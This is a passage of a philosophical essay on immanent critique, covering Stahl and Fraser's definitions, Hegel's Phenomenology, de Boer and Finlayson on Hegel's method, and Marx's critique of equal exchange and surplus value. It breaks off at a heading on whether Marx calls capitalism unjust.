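# Immanent critique: revising standards from within, from Hegel to critical theory

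## Criticism from outside, internal criticism and immanent critique

Immanent critique (from "immanent", meaning dwelling within) is a method of criticism in philosophy and social theory. The critic draws her standards from the practice or way of thinking she criticises, and aims to change both those standards and the conduct they govern. The method derives from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who described a test of knowledge in which the standard changes together with the claim being tested. Karl Marx applied the method to capitalist society. In the twentieth century it was adopted by most of the Frankfurt School, a loose tradition of philosophers and social scientists that began in the 1930s at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) describes it as a third model of critique,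 alongside the familiar internal and external models.

A standard is any norm, ideal or goal by which people judge conduct, beliefs or institutions. In *What is Immanent Critique?*, the social philosopher Titus Stahl (2013) reserves the term "social critique" for judgements on practices rather than individual acts. A complaint about his friend John's lateness is social critique if the lateness belongs to a local custom of never arriving at the promised time, but not if it comes from John's own habits.

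An external critic justifies her standard without reference to the practice she criticises. She might measure a modern economy against the moral teaching of the Bible, or against the American philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are permissible only if they benefit the worst off. Her method does not depend on whether the people she criticises accept the standard. An internal critic starts from a standard they do accept. Stahl's example is a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as protectors of human rights worldwide, while the country's actions show no regard for those rights. The internal critic points out this inconsistency without revising the standard.

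An immanent critic also starts from inside a practice, but her criticism covers more. On Stahl's definition, she evaluates both what people do and how they understand it, by standards that are "in some sense" internal to the practice, and she wants both to change. Much of the later argument is about what the vague phrase "in some sense" means.

In *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, the philosopher Rachel Fraser (2023) uses an example to distinguish the internal critic from the immanent one. Her example is a society with a meritocratic ideal. Its members believe that work and talent, rather than birth, should decide how a person's life goes, and that unequal outcomes are fair so long as talent produced them. An internal critic finds that birth still determines people's prospects more than talent or hard work does, and complains that the society falls short of its ideal. He assumes that the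 society could do better, and might propose scholarships or stricter rules against nepotism.

The immanent critic argues that the society could not live up to the ideal at all. The ideal permits large rewards for the talented, and those who win them pass on their gains to their children. In time, inherited advantage shapes people's lives more than talent does, which makes the society unjust by the same ideal its members were following. Critics in this tradition call this a practical contradiction, meaning that following a norm regularly produces violations of it. If the diagnosis is right, trying harder will not help, and the members have a reason to change the ideal itself, perhaps by limiting how much anyone may earn from success.

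Fraser says she is not committed to these claims and uses them only as an illustration. Her caution is warranted, because the immanent critic's case rests on an empirical generalisation. If a steep inheritance tax and good public schools could stop advantage from passing down the generations, the failure was contingent and the internal critic's diagnosis was right. One therefore needs some sociology, as well as the wording of an ideal, to tell whether its failure calls for internal or immanent critique.

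### Why anyone wants a third kind

The external critic has to explain why her standard applies to the people she criticises. She may say that there are principles of justice that are true whatever anyone thinks. That may be so, but she then has to explain how she knows them and why she, rather than her opponents, picked the right ones. Or she may say, with the contractualists, that the right principles are those reasonable people would agree to under suitable conditions. Fraser reports an objection to this that goes back to Hegel. Different conditions yield different agreements, and there seems to be no way of knowing which conditions are relevant without already knowing which principles are correct.

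Even if the external critic overcomes both difficulties, Stahl sees another. A participant in the practice may still ask why moral concerns so remote from it should matter more than the standards he already lives by. Fraser separates this complaint from the earlier ones by distinguishing whether a standard binds people from whether they are disposed to treat it as a reason. A cruel custom may be wrong even if nobody who follows it can be brought to see why. Critics in the immanent tradition want to answer both questions because they regard criticism that cannot move anyone as politically useless.

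Internal critique avoids these troubles because the addressees have already accepted the standard, but the critic can ask only for consistency. An internal critic could raise no objection to a society of contented slave-owners whose beliefs match their conduct. Stahl points out that people often do evil without any inconsistency. He adds that some practices are better than their participants' account of them, so bringing the practice into line with the account could make things worse. A demand for consistency also does not settle whether the conduct or the professed standard should change. The foreign-policy makers in his example could satisfy it either by respecting human rights or by ceasing to claim that they care about them.

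Immanent critique is supposed to combine the strengths of external and internal criticism by using a standard that is grounded in the lives of the people criticised but independent enough of their present beliefs to correct those beliefs. Stahl thinks this combination creates difficulties, and he sets out three questions that any theory of immanent critique must answer to be even remotely plausible.

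One question is how the hidden standard exists in a practice. It cannot just be a regularity in what people do, because the critic uses it to find fault with what they regularly do. It cannot be what they consciously believe either, because measuring a practice against its members' beliefs is internal critique. The standard must therefore be present in some other way. Stahl calls this a question of social ontology, the study of what kinds of thing exist in the social world.

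Another difficulty is how a critic can know what the standard is. A practice may contain several candidates, with no reliable way to decide among them. In the meritocratic society, for example, people think that birth should not decide a person's prospects, and presumably they also think that good parents do all they can for their children. If a successful couple buys a better education for their daughter, critics can disagree about whether the couple has violated the society's deepest standard or fulfilled it.

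Even if the standard exists and the critic has identified it correctly, it may still lack normative authority, meaning that people accept it but it doesn't really give them reason to comply. Fraser borrows an example from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person must be answered in the third person. Someone who ignores this rule has done nothing wrong, yet the rule is as much a part of formal correspondence as any rule could be. Being part of a practice is therefore not enough to give a standard authority. Fraser concludes that immanent critics have no good answer to this problem, at least when they criticize a whole society. In *The Mechanics of Critique*, Michael O'Connor offers a model of immanent critique that he thinks meets her challenge.

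### Repairing a practice or replacing its standard

Some immanent critics accept what Fraser calls a containment constraint, which allows a critic to appeal only to principles that the society already contains. A society can contain a principle that its members do not affirm, since the principle may be embedded in their institutions, or a critic may arrive at it by interpreting what they say and do. Even so, the constraint invites the charge of conservatism. A critic who observes it can condemn much of what happens in her society, but she seems unable to call for anything that the society does not in some way already endorse. The charge has also come from within the tradition. Stahl (2019), in *Immanent Critique*, a short entry on the Frankfurt School philosopher Jürgen Habermas, reports that Habermas gave up an early version of the method partly because he thought that reconstructing a society's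 understanding of itself was inherently conservative.

Fraser illustrates the worry with two eighteenth-century feminists who both wanted education for women. On her account, the English writer Mary Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her readers already held, arguing that educated women make better wives and more sensible mothers. Fraser calls this reparative critique because it asks a society to do better by its existing standards. The French playwright and pamphleteer Olympe de Gouges argued that women should be educated because they are men's equals. This was transformative critique, which demands that society adopt a new standard. A critic bound by the containment constraint could apparently make Wollstonecraft's argument but not de Gouges's.

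The contrast is useful, though neither text fits it neatly. In dedicating *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) to the French statesman Talleyrand, Wollstonecraft does say her main argument is that woman, unless educated to be "the companion of man", will hold back the progress of knowledge and virtue. The ninth chapter adds that it is vain to expect good wives and mothers while women depend wholly on their husbands. But she also makes claims that few of her readers in 1792 can have fully shared. The same chapter puts women's first duty "to themselves as rational creatures", ranks their duty as citizens (which includes a mother's duties) second, and suggests that women ought to have representatives in government. Her introduction proposes to consider women first as human creatures and only afterwards in their particular role.

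De Gouges is hard to place for the opposite reason. *The Rights of Woman* (1791) mentions women's education only briefly. In it she demands equal rights across the board, and she addresses the demand to men who had just made a revolution in the name of equal rights. She accuses man of claiming those rights for himself while he commands her sex like a despot. The core of the pamphlet, *The Declaration of the Rights of Woman*, parallels the revolutionaries' declaration for men. Its first article states that woman is born free and remains man's equal in rights, and its sixth opens public positions to both sexes with no distinctions except talent and virtue. One could fairly read this as internal critique, because the deputies had proclaimed a principle and then failed to apply it to half the people it covered.

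Which reading is correct depends on what the revolutionaries' standard was. If it gave equal rights to all human beings, de Gouges asked them to keep to it, but if it covered only men, she asked them to replace it. The revolutionaries' words fit the wider standard and their conduct fits the narrower one, so the case raises Stahl's questions about where a standard exists and how a critic can know it.

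They also lead to the central dilemma for immanent critique. If the old standard already contained the new one, what was revised? If it did not, in what sense did the new standard come from within?

If the old standard already contained the new one, the members of the practice have come to recognise a commitment they had all along, rather than changed it. This can still have large effects. A theorem can surprise people who have accepted the axioms for years, and a society that came to see that its principles covered women would have to rewrite most of its laws. But the critic can lead people only to conclusions that their existing commitments already supported, so the charge of conservatism still applies in a milder form.

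The other possibility is that the new standard goes beyond the old. Marx seems to have wanted this when he wrote, in a letter of 1843, that critics should develop new principles for the world out of the world's own principles. The contemporary critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi defends a version of this idea. As Fraser presents her view, the critic begins with a society's existing norms but may propose one found nowhere in that society, provided that she reached it by understanding how the existing norm fails. The new norm has authority because it solves the problem that the old one created.

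The weak point in immanent critique is the step from a standard's failure to its replacement. If rewarding talent really does destroy equality of opportunity, a society that learned this might cap the rewards, abandon unequal rewards altogether, distribute the best positions by lottery, or decide that birth is an acceptable way of settling people's prospects and drop that half of the ideal. Each response would remove the contradiction. A critic who picks one because it is fairer needs a standard of fairness, and she must again explain where that standard came from. Fraser says that Jaeggi's procedure is underspecified, and she doubts that anyone could specify it fully.

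The dilemma is sharpest when the standard is a final goal, something people pursue for its own sake. Means are easier to revise from within. If a society promotes the talented only to fill its offices with competent people, and discovers that the policy fills them with the children of the previous office-holders, it has an ordinary reason to change the policy and can look for one that better serves competent government. The immanent critic of meritocracy may be doing no more than this. She may treat "birth should not decide" as the goal and unequal reward as a dispensable means to it, in which case her argument is internal critique that tests the means against the goal. But if people believe that talent deserves its rewards simply because that is just, they have no further goal to guide them in correcting the ideal.

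The same dilemma arises for a single person examining a final goal. If she uses only the criteria that the goal supplies, it seems she can discover only what the goal already required. If she uses any other criteria, she is judging the goal from outside and needs a reason to give those criteria authority over it.

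## Hegel: a standard that changes when it is tested

Hegel faced a version of this dilemma in the theory of knowledge. His *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) examines a series of views about what knowing is, beginning with a simple trust in the senses. In the Introduction, he asks how anyone could examine these views fairly. To test a claim to knowledge, an examiner checks whether it meets a standard, but at the start of the inquiry nobody has shown which standard is right. If the examiner defends her standard by a second one, she needs a third to defend the second, and if she doesn't defend it, she is merely asserting it. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

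Hegel argues early on that a philosopher cannot show that science is better than ordinary knowledge just by asserting it. An ordinary person can assert the opposite, and "one arid assurance is just as valid as another". The philosopher also cannot appeal to hints of something better in the ordinary view, because she would then be relying on the view she calls untrue. Hegel gives his own solution in paragraphs 79 to 87.

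### How a knower can test herself

Hegel calls each view of knowing a "shape of consciousness" and writes as if consciousness itself did the testing. His argument is easier to follow if one imagines a person who holds the view. Whenever she knows an object, he says in paragraph 82, she distinguishes her knowledge of it from the object itself, which she takes to be something in its own right whether or not she knows it. Hegel calls the first "knowing" and the second "truth", or what the object is "in itself".

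In paragraph 83, Hegel raises the difficulty facing any external critic. Suppose an observer studies the knower and forms a theory of what knowledge really is. The theory is the observer's, and the knower does not have to accept it as a measure of her beliefs. Hegel replies in paragraph 84 that the observer does not need to bring a theory. The knower already has a standard in her own idea of what the object is in itself, and she can compare what she knows with that idea.

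In an example that is not Hegel's, a woman buys a coat under shop lamps and believes it is navy. She thinks a coat simply has a colour, which anyone with good eyes can see. In the street the coat looks black, so she corrects herself, but when she goes back inside it looks navy again. Looking harder won't settle the matter, since looking gave her both answers. She may then give up her idea of colour and decide that a coat's colour is how it looks to people in certain conditions, such as daylight. If she does, she will test her beliefs about colour by looking in daylight, rather than in whatever light she happens to be in.

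Hegel describes this step in paragraph 85. When a knower alters her knowledge because it doesn't match its object, her conception of the object changes too, even though it seemed that only her knowledge had to change. This is because her knowledge was of the object as she conceived it. That conception was her standard, so she has tested the standard as well as the claim.

This is too strong as a generalization. Someone who thought her keys were in the drawer and finds them in her pocket has corrected a belief without revising her idea of what keys are. The standard comes into question only when the knower's conception of the object guarantees the failure, so that no correction made under that conception can last. The same condition distinguished immanent from internal critique in the meritocracy example.

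In his analysis of the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, J. N. Findlay remarks that paragraph 84 seems to be pure subjective idealism, because the knower tests her ideas only against other ideas of hers. He also offers a kinder reading, on which objects as they are in themselves are always more or less adequately present to her, and she replaces a less adequate view of them with a better one. The example of the coat gives this reading some support. The woman could discover that her idea of colour was wrong because it did not determine how the coat would look in the street. But this discovery shows only that her old account of colour fails, not that the daylight account is true.

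Hegel reserves the word "experience" for this kind of change, in which a new object arises for the knower from the failure of the old one. As he explains in paragraph 86, the knower first takes the object to be something in itself, then learns that it was so only for her. This relation between the object and herself becomes what she now takes to be real. The woman with the coat fits this description fairly well. She took navy to be a quality of the cloth, learned that it was how the cloth looked to her under a lamp, and came to think of colour as depending partly on viewers and lighting.

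### Determinate negation

Hegel argues that the knower gains something from failure, because the specific way a position fails gives content to the position that replaces it. He calls this determinate negation. In paragraph 79 he contrasts it with the view of a sceptic who sees one claim to knowledge fail and concludes that there is nothing to know. This sceptic waits for the next claim and throws it "into the same empty abyss", ignoring which claim failed and how. Hegel answers that the nothing the sceptic is left with always results from the failure of a particular position, and so it has content.

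A modest version of this claim is hard to deny. Someone who knows why a view failed knows more than someone who never held it, and can rule out any successor with the same fault. Hegel goes much further, saying in the same paragraph that once the knower grasps the result properly, a new form "has thereby immediately arisen", and that the complete series of forms follows of its own accord. In paragraph 80 he adds that the series has a fixed goal, the point at which concept and object correspond and knowledge no longer has to go beyond itself.

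The coat example already shows how the two versions differ. The woman could also have concluded that colour is a physical property of the cloth which lamplight disguises, or that nothing really has a colour. Each conclusion takes account of how her first idea failed, so the failure alone does not determine which one she should draw. Hegel's answer has to lie in the particular transitions he describes, and the first one and the most famous one are good test cases.

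### "Now it is night"

The first shape Hegel examines is sense-certainty, the view that the best knowledge is direct acquaintance with a single thing present to the senses. A person who holds this view adds no concepts and makes no comparisons, because in her view these would come between her and the thing. Her standard for the object is that it be just this individual item, and her standard for knowledge is that it take the item in as it is.

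Hegel asks the knower what the "now" is, and she answers that now it is night. He proposes writing this down, arguing that a truth loses nothing by being written down or kept. At noon the next day, the written sentence is false. Yet the word "now" applies to noon as well as it did to midnight, which is possible only because it never meant the night in particular. "Here" works the same way, since the knower who says that here is a tree need only turn around to find that here is a house. She meant to express a unique item, but her words fit any item. Hegel calls what such words express a universal.

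She can retreat in two ways. She may say that the certainty lies in her and not in the object, so that now it is night because *she* sees it. But another person standing elsewhere sees a house where she sees a tree, with the same right to be certain, and "I" turns out to be as general a word as "now". Or she may stop talking, keep to her own present moment and point to it. But by the time she has pointed, that moment has gone. She has picked out a stretch of time containing many such moments, as an hour contains minutes, and she has grasped it as one thing only by holding its parts together.

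The standard was an individual grasped without any concept, and it failed because every attempt to identify the individual brought in something general. Because of this failure, the next shape, perception, has an object that is general from the start. The perceiver takes herself to know a thing with many properties that other things can share, such as a piece of salt that is white, sharp to the taste and cubical. According to the translator's comments in *Hegel's Phenomenology of Mind*, an English version of the book, this object is more stable than the one before. In sense-certainty the universal vanished as soon as it appeared, whereas the perceiver starts from a fairly constant object. Her new problem is to explain how one thing holds its many properties together.

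"Now" refers to the time when someone says it, so the knower's sentence would have been as true at noon as at midnight if she had written the date and hour beside it. A modern reader will probably raise this as an objection, but it does not help sense-certainty. Dates and hours belong to a system for relating events to one another, and a person who needs that system to say what she knows is no longer claiming to know without concepts.

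A better objection is that she never promised to say anything. Perhaps she is acquainted with the night but cannot put what she knows into words. Hegel answers that what she cannot express she merely means, and that this is the least true thing of all. His answer assumes a link between knowledge and expression that a stubborn defender of sense-certainty might reject. One can reply on Hegel's behalf that she claims to know *this* and not something else, which commits her to being able to pick it out. If so, her own view supports the demand that she say what she knows. If she refuses even to pick it out, Hegel has not refuted her, but it is no longer clear what she is claiming.

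She learns from the failure that her next object must have a general character. It is less clear that this object must be a *thing with properties*, since she might have turned to events, or to places at which qualities occur. So the first transition supports the modest version of determinate negation better than the strong one.

### The lord and the bondsman

By the fourth chapter the standard has changed more radically. In *Hegel's Transition to Self-consciousness in the Phenomenology*, Bowman calls the change an inversion. In the first three shapes the knower took the true to be outside her mind and independent of it, while in self-consciousness she takes true being to be thought itself. She now asks whether she really is the free and independent being she takes herself to be, rather than whether she has grasped an object correctly.

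Consuming or destroying things satisfies such a person only briefly, because each act of desire needs a fresh object, which shows that she depends on objects. Only another self-conscious being can freely give her the confirmation she needs. Hegel holds that self-consciousness exists fully only when another acknowledges it. He then imagines two people who each want this recognition without giving it. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he values his independence above survival. If one dies, the survivor has gained nothing, because a corpse cannot recognise anyone. If one gives in to save his life, he becomes a bondsman, a servant who works for the other, and the winner becomes his lord.

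The lord appears to have met the standard. Another self-conscious being treats him as independent, and he can enjoy things without producing them. But he regards the bondsman as dependent, scarcely more than a tool, so the bondsman's recognition cannot give him what he fought for. It is like praise from someone who would be punished for withholding it. The lord also depends on the bondsman, whose labour supplies everything he enjoys.

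This case is closer to social criticism than sense-certainty is, and it has the structure of a practical contradiction. The lord wants recognition from someone whose recognition counts, but by subordinating the bondsman, he destroys what would have made it count. Trying harder would make the failure worse, because the bondsman's recognition counts for less the more completely the lord dominates him.

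The master has to revise his goal as well as his means. His goal was more specific than recognition, since he wanted an independence that needed nobody and also wanted another person to confirm it. These two demands conflict. If he keeps the demand for confirmation, he has to change his idea of independence to one that allows for reliance on someone he respects. This changes what he is aiming at, and he can reach the new aim through something he already wanted. If he had only wanted recognition and found that domination was a bad way of getting it, his goal would be unchanged and the example would show nothing about revising a final goal.

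The bondsman comes closer than the lord to the independence that the lord's position promised. He has felt the fear of death, which shook everything he had taken to be fixed in his life, and he has learned to hold back his own desires. While the lord merely uses things up, the bondsman shapes objects that outlast his effort, and he finds in them evidence of his own mind.

Hegel thinks recognition must be mutual, and readers often take this to be the moral of the lord and bondsman story. The translator's comments describe the equality of selves as the truth that the struggle has to bring out. But the next shape is Stoicism rather than mutual recognition. The Stoic finds freedom in his own thinking, whether he sits on a throne or lies in chains. He takes from the bondsman the discovery that he has a mind of his own, and leaves the relation between lord and bondsman as it was.

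The lord's failure also does not by itself lead to equality for everyone. He could keep his bondsmen and seek recognition from other lords, whose opinion he does respect, as aristocrats have commonly done. He could also stop caring what anyone thinks of him. Hegel would say that the lord cannot stop caring, because a self-conscious being needs recognition. He could object to the first option that a lord who withholds recognition from some people has misunderstood what earns it from anyone. Both answers may be correct, but they rest on a theory of what persons are, and the lord's disappointment with his bondsman does not prove that theory.

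### What the observer adds

Besides the knower, the *Phenomenology* has an observer, the philosopher (or reader) who follows her from one shape of consciousness to the next. In paragraph 85, Hegel says that the observer only has to look on, because the knower supplies both the claim and the standard and compares the two herself.

Paragraph 87 complicates this. Hegel notes that people ordinarily learn that a belief is false by happening upon some other object. In his account, however, the new object develops out of the old one, through what he calls a reversal of consciousness. The knower finds herself with a new object and does not know how she came by it, because the development goes on, in Hegel's phrase, behind her back. Only the observer sees that the second object is the result of the first. This way of looking at the matter, which Hegel calls "our addition", turns a series of experiences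 into a scientific progression.

Hegel tries to limit the observer's addition to form. The content of each new shape is present to the knower, he says, and the observer grasps only how it arose. If he is right, the observer brings in no outside standard. The lord is disappointed whether or not a philosopher is watching, and the philosopher only connects that disappointment with what follows.

The limit is hard to maintain. The observer asked the defender of sense-certainty what the "now" is and suggested writing the answer down. More importantly, the observer decides which of several possible successors counts as the result of a failure. The questions are defensible if the knower's own claims commit her to answering them, as those of sense-certainty's defender arguably do. But the choice of successor can't be defended this way when the knower's commitments leave several options open, as the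 lord's do.

The division of labour also makes the method difficult to use on living people. If only the observer can see the link between an old standard and a new one, the person who changes her standard has not changed it *for* the reason that the observer sees. To her, the new standard has simply appeared. Hegel's answer is that the two points of view eventually meet. Findlay explains in his gloss on the closing paragraph that the shapes are not fully conscious of their place in a continuous history until the end. She can therefore see the justification in retrospect, if she reaches the end.

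*On Immanent Critique in Hegel's Phenomenology* (2018) distinguishes two meanings that writers after Hegel have given to "immanent critique", and finds both in the *Phenomenology*. The first is judging an object by its internal norms, and the second is accounting for one's own standpoint with reference to the object. The second meaning helps to explain why Hegel wants an observer. A philosopher who can show how her standpoint grew out of the views she criticises no longer has to merely assert it, though she still has to show that those views could not have led anywhere else.

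### De Boer on the hidden criterion

Karin de Boer, in *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique* (2012), argues that Hegel did have a standard of his own from the beginning. Her evidence starts with an 1802 essay, which Hegel largely wrote, for a journal he edited with the philosopher Friedrich Schelling. The essay says that a genuine critic needs a standard independent both of herself and of the person she criticises, and Hegel finds it in the idea of philosophy. He holds that every real philosophy contains this idea, so none can object that it is being judged by a standard foreign to it. According to de Boer, Hegel tacitly assumes that the idea requires a philosophy to form a system and to reconcile oppositions, such as that between inner and outer.

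She thinks these demands remain hidden in the *Phenomenology*. Hegel treats each standard in the book, even that of sense-certainty, as a limited form of reason, and he has already defined reason as the capacity to overcome fixed oppositions and develop into a system. So it is no surprise that the series ends in a system that has overcome those oppositions. On her view the standard is partly immanent and partly external. Critics find it in the position they criticise, but only because they have first declared it universal and therefore present in every position.

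This argument gets much of its force from a comparison with Hegel's predecessor Immanuel Kant. Kant too claimed to criticise reason by a standard drawn from reason itself. His standard was that knowledge needs intuition, meaning that objects must be given to the mind and thought alone cannot produce knowledge of them. Hegel claimed that his own standard, that philosophy must overcome oppositions, also came from reason, and Kant's philosophy fails to meet it. If two philosophers examine reason and arrive at different standards, at least one of them brought his standard to the examination instead of finding it in reason.

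De Boer finds the same pattern in the *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel's account of the modern state. Hegel saw that a market society produces both extravagance and misery, and he doubted that it could control the growth of poverty. He still thought the state was strong enough to bring these forces into harmony with the whole. De Boer asks why the unifying tendency should count as more essential than the disruptive one when modern societies contain both. Hegel can rank them only because he has already decided that the state is the universal and the market a subordinate part of it. She adds that Marx, who objected that Hegel's state rested on bourgeois values, needed a universal standard of his own.

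The best reply separates the failure of a shape from the choice of its successor. Sense-certainty breaks down because its defender cannot pick out the individual she claims to know. Neither the reader nor Hegel has to believe that philosophy must form a system for that argument to work. De Boer herself notes that the Hegel scholar Stephen Houlgate thinks the conception of critique in the *Phenomenology* differs substantially from that of 1802. If he is right, we cannot assume that the demands of the early essay carry over to the later book, and have to look for them in each transition. Also, every standard, including the correct ones, was first formulated by somebody at a particular time and place, so such an origin is no objection to a standard.

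This reply defends the negative half of Hegel's method better than the positive half. When a standard fails and several others could replace it, something has to select among them, and a prior preference for unity and system would explain Hegel's selections rather well. De Boer does not conclude that philosophers should abandon the method, but she wants critics to stop posing as impartial observers and to acknowledge their own part in producing the standards they use. She thinks this leaves critics with a dilemma, because presenting their standards as universal conceals where the standards came from, while admitting where they came from may deprive them of their force.

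### Did Hegel invent the method?

De Boer notes that Hegel never called his method immanent critique. In *Hegel, Adorno and the origins of immanent criticism*, Gordon Finlayson (2014) examines whether Hegel practised it. He considers what he calls the Continuity Thesis, the standard story that the method descends from Hegel through Marx to the Frankfurt School, above all to the philosopher Theodor Adorno (1903–1969). Finlayson identifies four claims in this story: Hegel originated immanent criticism, his dialectical method is a method of immanent criticism, Adorno practised it and accepted the name, and Adorno's own dialectic is fundamentally Hegelian. "Dialectic" here means the process by which a position turns into its successor through its own contradictions.

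Finlayson rejects the story as a whole, but he grants that Adorno endorsed the term, and cites him doing so as late as 1968. He disputes the claims about Hegel and about what Adorno could take from him. He observes that criticism is nearly always negative, whereas Hegel's dialectic both cancels a position and preserves it, and rises by such steps to a complete system that returns to its starting point. Hegel had already used the word "critique" in the 1802 essay, so Finlayson thinks he later deliberately avoided it as a name for his method. On the origins of internal criticism, Finlayson quotes writers who trace it back to Socrates, or who credit the critic Friedrich Schlegel with judging a work of art by its own immanent form.

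How much of this to accept depends on what counts as criticism. If criticism is only fault-finding, it is just one part of Hegel's method. On Stahl's definition, however, an immanent critic aims to change standards as well as conduct, so a method that yields a new standard looks like a thorough case of immanent critique. It also doesn't prove much that Hegel doesn't use the term, since he describes the practice in the preface to the *Phenomenology*, where he says that a refutation should develop out of a position's own principle and not from assertions made outside it. A better argument against Hegel's originality is that Socrates also refuted people from premises they accepted, and de Boer regards Kant as the first modern philosopher to draw the standard of critique from reason itself. Hegel can more plausibly claim as his own the thesis of paragraph 85, that a failed test alters the standard.

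Karen Ng defends the link between Hegel and Marx by arguing that Hegel's concept of the Idea is structurally parallel to Marx's concept of species-being, his term for what is distinctive of human life. On her reading, both concern the relation between life and self-consciousness, a relation that ideologies distort. This shared concern would link Hegel and Marx by more than a technique of argument, but it would not show that they used the same technique.

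Finlayson also criticises commentators who assume that Adorno could simply adopt Hegel's dialectic and its component ideas. For Hegel, the negative result of a contradiction is also positive, and Adorno distrusted the completed system to which those positive results lead. *Adorno's Reconception of the Dialectic* (2011) suggests a reply by describing Adorno as taking determinate negation, immanent critique and experience from Hegel and trying to free them from the system to which Hegel had subordinated them. Whether he could do so depends on which version of determinate negation he needed. The modest version, that a failure teaches something specific, doesn't require a system, but the strong version, that each failure produces its one proper successor, probably does.

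Finlayson is somewhat more generous about the connection in his later foreword, *How not to read Hegel*. He calls Adorno the least reliable interpreter of Hegel in the Frankfurt School, but says that Adorno thinks like a Hegelian insofar as he adopts what he takes to be Hegel's method.

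## Marx, Horkheimer and Adorno: criticising a society by its own ideals

Hegel used the lord and bondsman in an argument about self-knowledge, and Marx looked for the same kind of failure in the institutions around him. In September 1843, in *Letters from the Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, he outlined a programme for a journal he was planning with the writer Arnold Ruge. He wrote that the reformers of the day knew what they wanted to leave behind but that none of them had an exact idea of what should come next, which he thought was an advantage. Earlier philosophers, he said, had kept the answer to every riddle in their desks, but the new critics would find the new world by criticising the old one. He therefore wanted no ready-made system like the one in *Voyage en Icarie*, a novel in which the communist Étienne Cabet described an ideal society.

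Marx thought a critic could start almost anywhere, but that the modern state was especially suitable, because the critic could work outwards from the conflict between its ideal function and the conditions it actually depends on. His example was a dispute that some socialists thought beneath them, over whether a legislature should represent social estates, such as the nobility, or the people at large. A critic who explains why representing the people is better wins the interest of a large party and then compels it to go further than it meant to, so the party's victory, Marx says, "is at the same time its defeat". If its members say that human beings should rule, and not property, they have given a reason against letting only property owners vote, and perhaps against the power of property outside parliament too.

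Both sides of the dilemma about revised standards appear in this letter. Marx promises new principles, but a few lines later he says that the world has long dreamed of something it only needs to become conscious of to possess, and that mankind is carrying out its old work, not beginning a new one. If so, the principles are new only to people who had not noticed them. He might reply that "human beings should rule" gains new content when someone applies it to factories as well as parliaments. But the party's members could answer that they meant it only for parliaments. Marx could ignore this objection in 1843 because he believed that reason had always existed, though not always in a reasonable form, which is close to the assumption de Boer finds hidden in Hegel.

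In the same year, Marx wrote a long commentary on Hegel's theory of the state, the *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, which he left unfinished and which was first published in 1927. In it he distinguishes vulgar from true criticism. Hegel had wanted an assembly of Estates to mediate between the monarch and civil society, the sphere of private work and trade. A vulgar critic sees that the powers in such a constitution oppose one another and finds contradictions everywhere. Marx compares this critic to people who once dismissed the Christian Trinity by pointing out that one is not three. A true critic of the Trinity shows how the idea arose in the human mind, and a true critic of the constitution explains why its contradictions had to arise. On Marx's account, conflicts within the legislature come from a deeper division between the political state and civil society, so rearranging the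 assembly could not end them.

This is an early form of the distinction between internal and immanent critique. A critic who only lists a society's contradictions can't tell whether the society could remove them one at a time, but a critic who explains their causes might. Marx adds that the explanation must follow "the proper logic of the proper object", and he accuses Hegel of finding the categories of his own logic wherever he looked. The explanation must therefore fit the facts about the particular institution. But it is not yet a condemnation. Someone could learn how people came to believe in the Trinity and go on believing in it, and a conflict that a society cannot avoid may be worth living with.

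### Equal exchange and unpaid labour

Twenty-four years later, in *Capital Volume One*, Marx worked out the most detailed example of this kind of criticism. He asks how anyone can make a profit if everything in a market sells for what it is worth. Marx assumes that a commodity's value depends on the labour time a society normally needs to produce it. He argues that the owner of money must therefore find a commodity that creates value when he uses it, and that this commodity is labour-power, a person's capacity to work. The value of labour-power is the value of what the worker needs to live on, and those needs depend partly on climate and custom.

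Marx calls the labour market "a very Eden of the innate rights of man". The worker and the employer meet there as legal equals, each acts by his own will and disposes only of what he owns, and they exchange equivalent for equivalent. But the worker is free in a double sense. He may sell his labour-power as he likes, and he is also free of anything else to sell, because he owns no materials or tools. He can therefore refuse any particular employer, but he must eventually work for one.

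Marx then gives the example of a spinning mill. It takes six hours of labour, which Marx equates with three shillings, to produce the worker's daily necessities, and the employer pays that sum for a day's labour-power. In six hours the worker spins ten pounds of cotton into yarn. The cotton cost ten shillings and the wear on the spindle two, so the employer has spent fifteen shillings on yarn worth fifteen. But he has bought the worker's labour-power for the whole working day, which lasts twelve hours.

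| | Six hours' work | Twelve hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s | 20s |
| Wear on the spindle | 2s | 4s |
| Labour-power | 3s | 3s |
| Total advanced | 15s | 27s |
| Value of the yarn | 15s (10 lb) | 30s (20 lb) |
| Surplus value | 0 | 3s |

When the working day doubles in Marx's example, the wage is the only amount that stays the same. The employer advances 27 shillings and sells the yarn for 30, having paid the full price for everything he bought. Marx insists that nobody has broken the laws of exchange.

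Over a single day, this looks like an ordinary bargain that favours one side, but the argument becomes more serious when Marx follows the money through several rounds of investment. A master spinner advances £10,000 and makes a surplus of £2,000. He invests that surplus and makes £400, which in turn yields £80. The political economists unanimously say that the first £10,000 came from the labour of the owner and his forefathers, and Marx accepts this for the sake of argument. But the £2,000 came entirely from unpaid labour, and the spinner uses part of it to hire more workers. In time the original sum shrinks to a tiny fraction of his capital, so he buys new labour almost entirely with the product of past labour.

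Marx says that the laws of private property have "changed into their very opposite". At first it seemed that a person acquired property through his own work, since he could get another man's goods only by giving up goods of his own. Now property gives the capitalist a right to the unpaid labour of others, and the worker cannot own what he makes. This happened because people followed the rules of exchange, not because they broke them.

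Whether this is a practical contradiction, like the one in the meritocratic society, depends on how one describes the norm. Every wage bargain complies with the rule that equals should exchange for equals, but a belief that helped to justify the rule, that people own what they or their families have worked for, no longer holds. If the rule and its justification belong to one standard, the standard undermines itself. A defender of capitalism can avoid the contradiction by separating the two, giving up the claim about labour and saying that property is legitimate whenever it comes from voluntary exchange.

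Most economists today also reject the theory that labour time determines value, and without it the three shillings no longer measure unpaid labour. The employer in Marx's example says he deserves a reward for investing money he could have squandered. Marx replies that there is nothing to reward him with, because the yarn is worth only the sum of what went into it. This reply is only as sound as Marx's theory of value. His point about dependence requires less theory. People who own enough can grow richer by hiring others, while people with nothing but their labour-power must keep selling it, and equal legal rights alone do not change this.

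### Does Marx call capitalism unjust?

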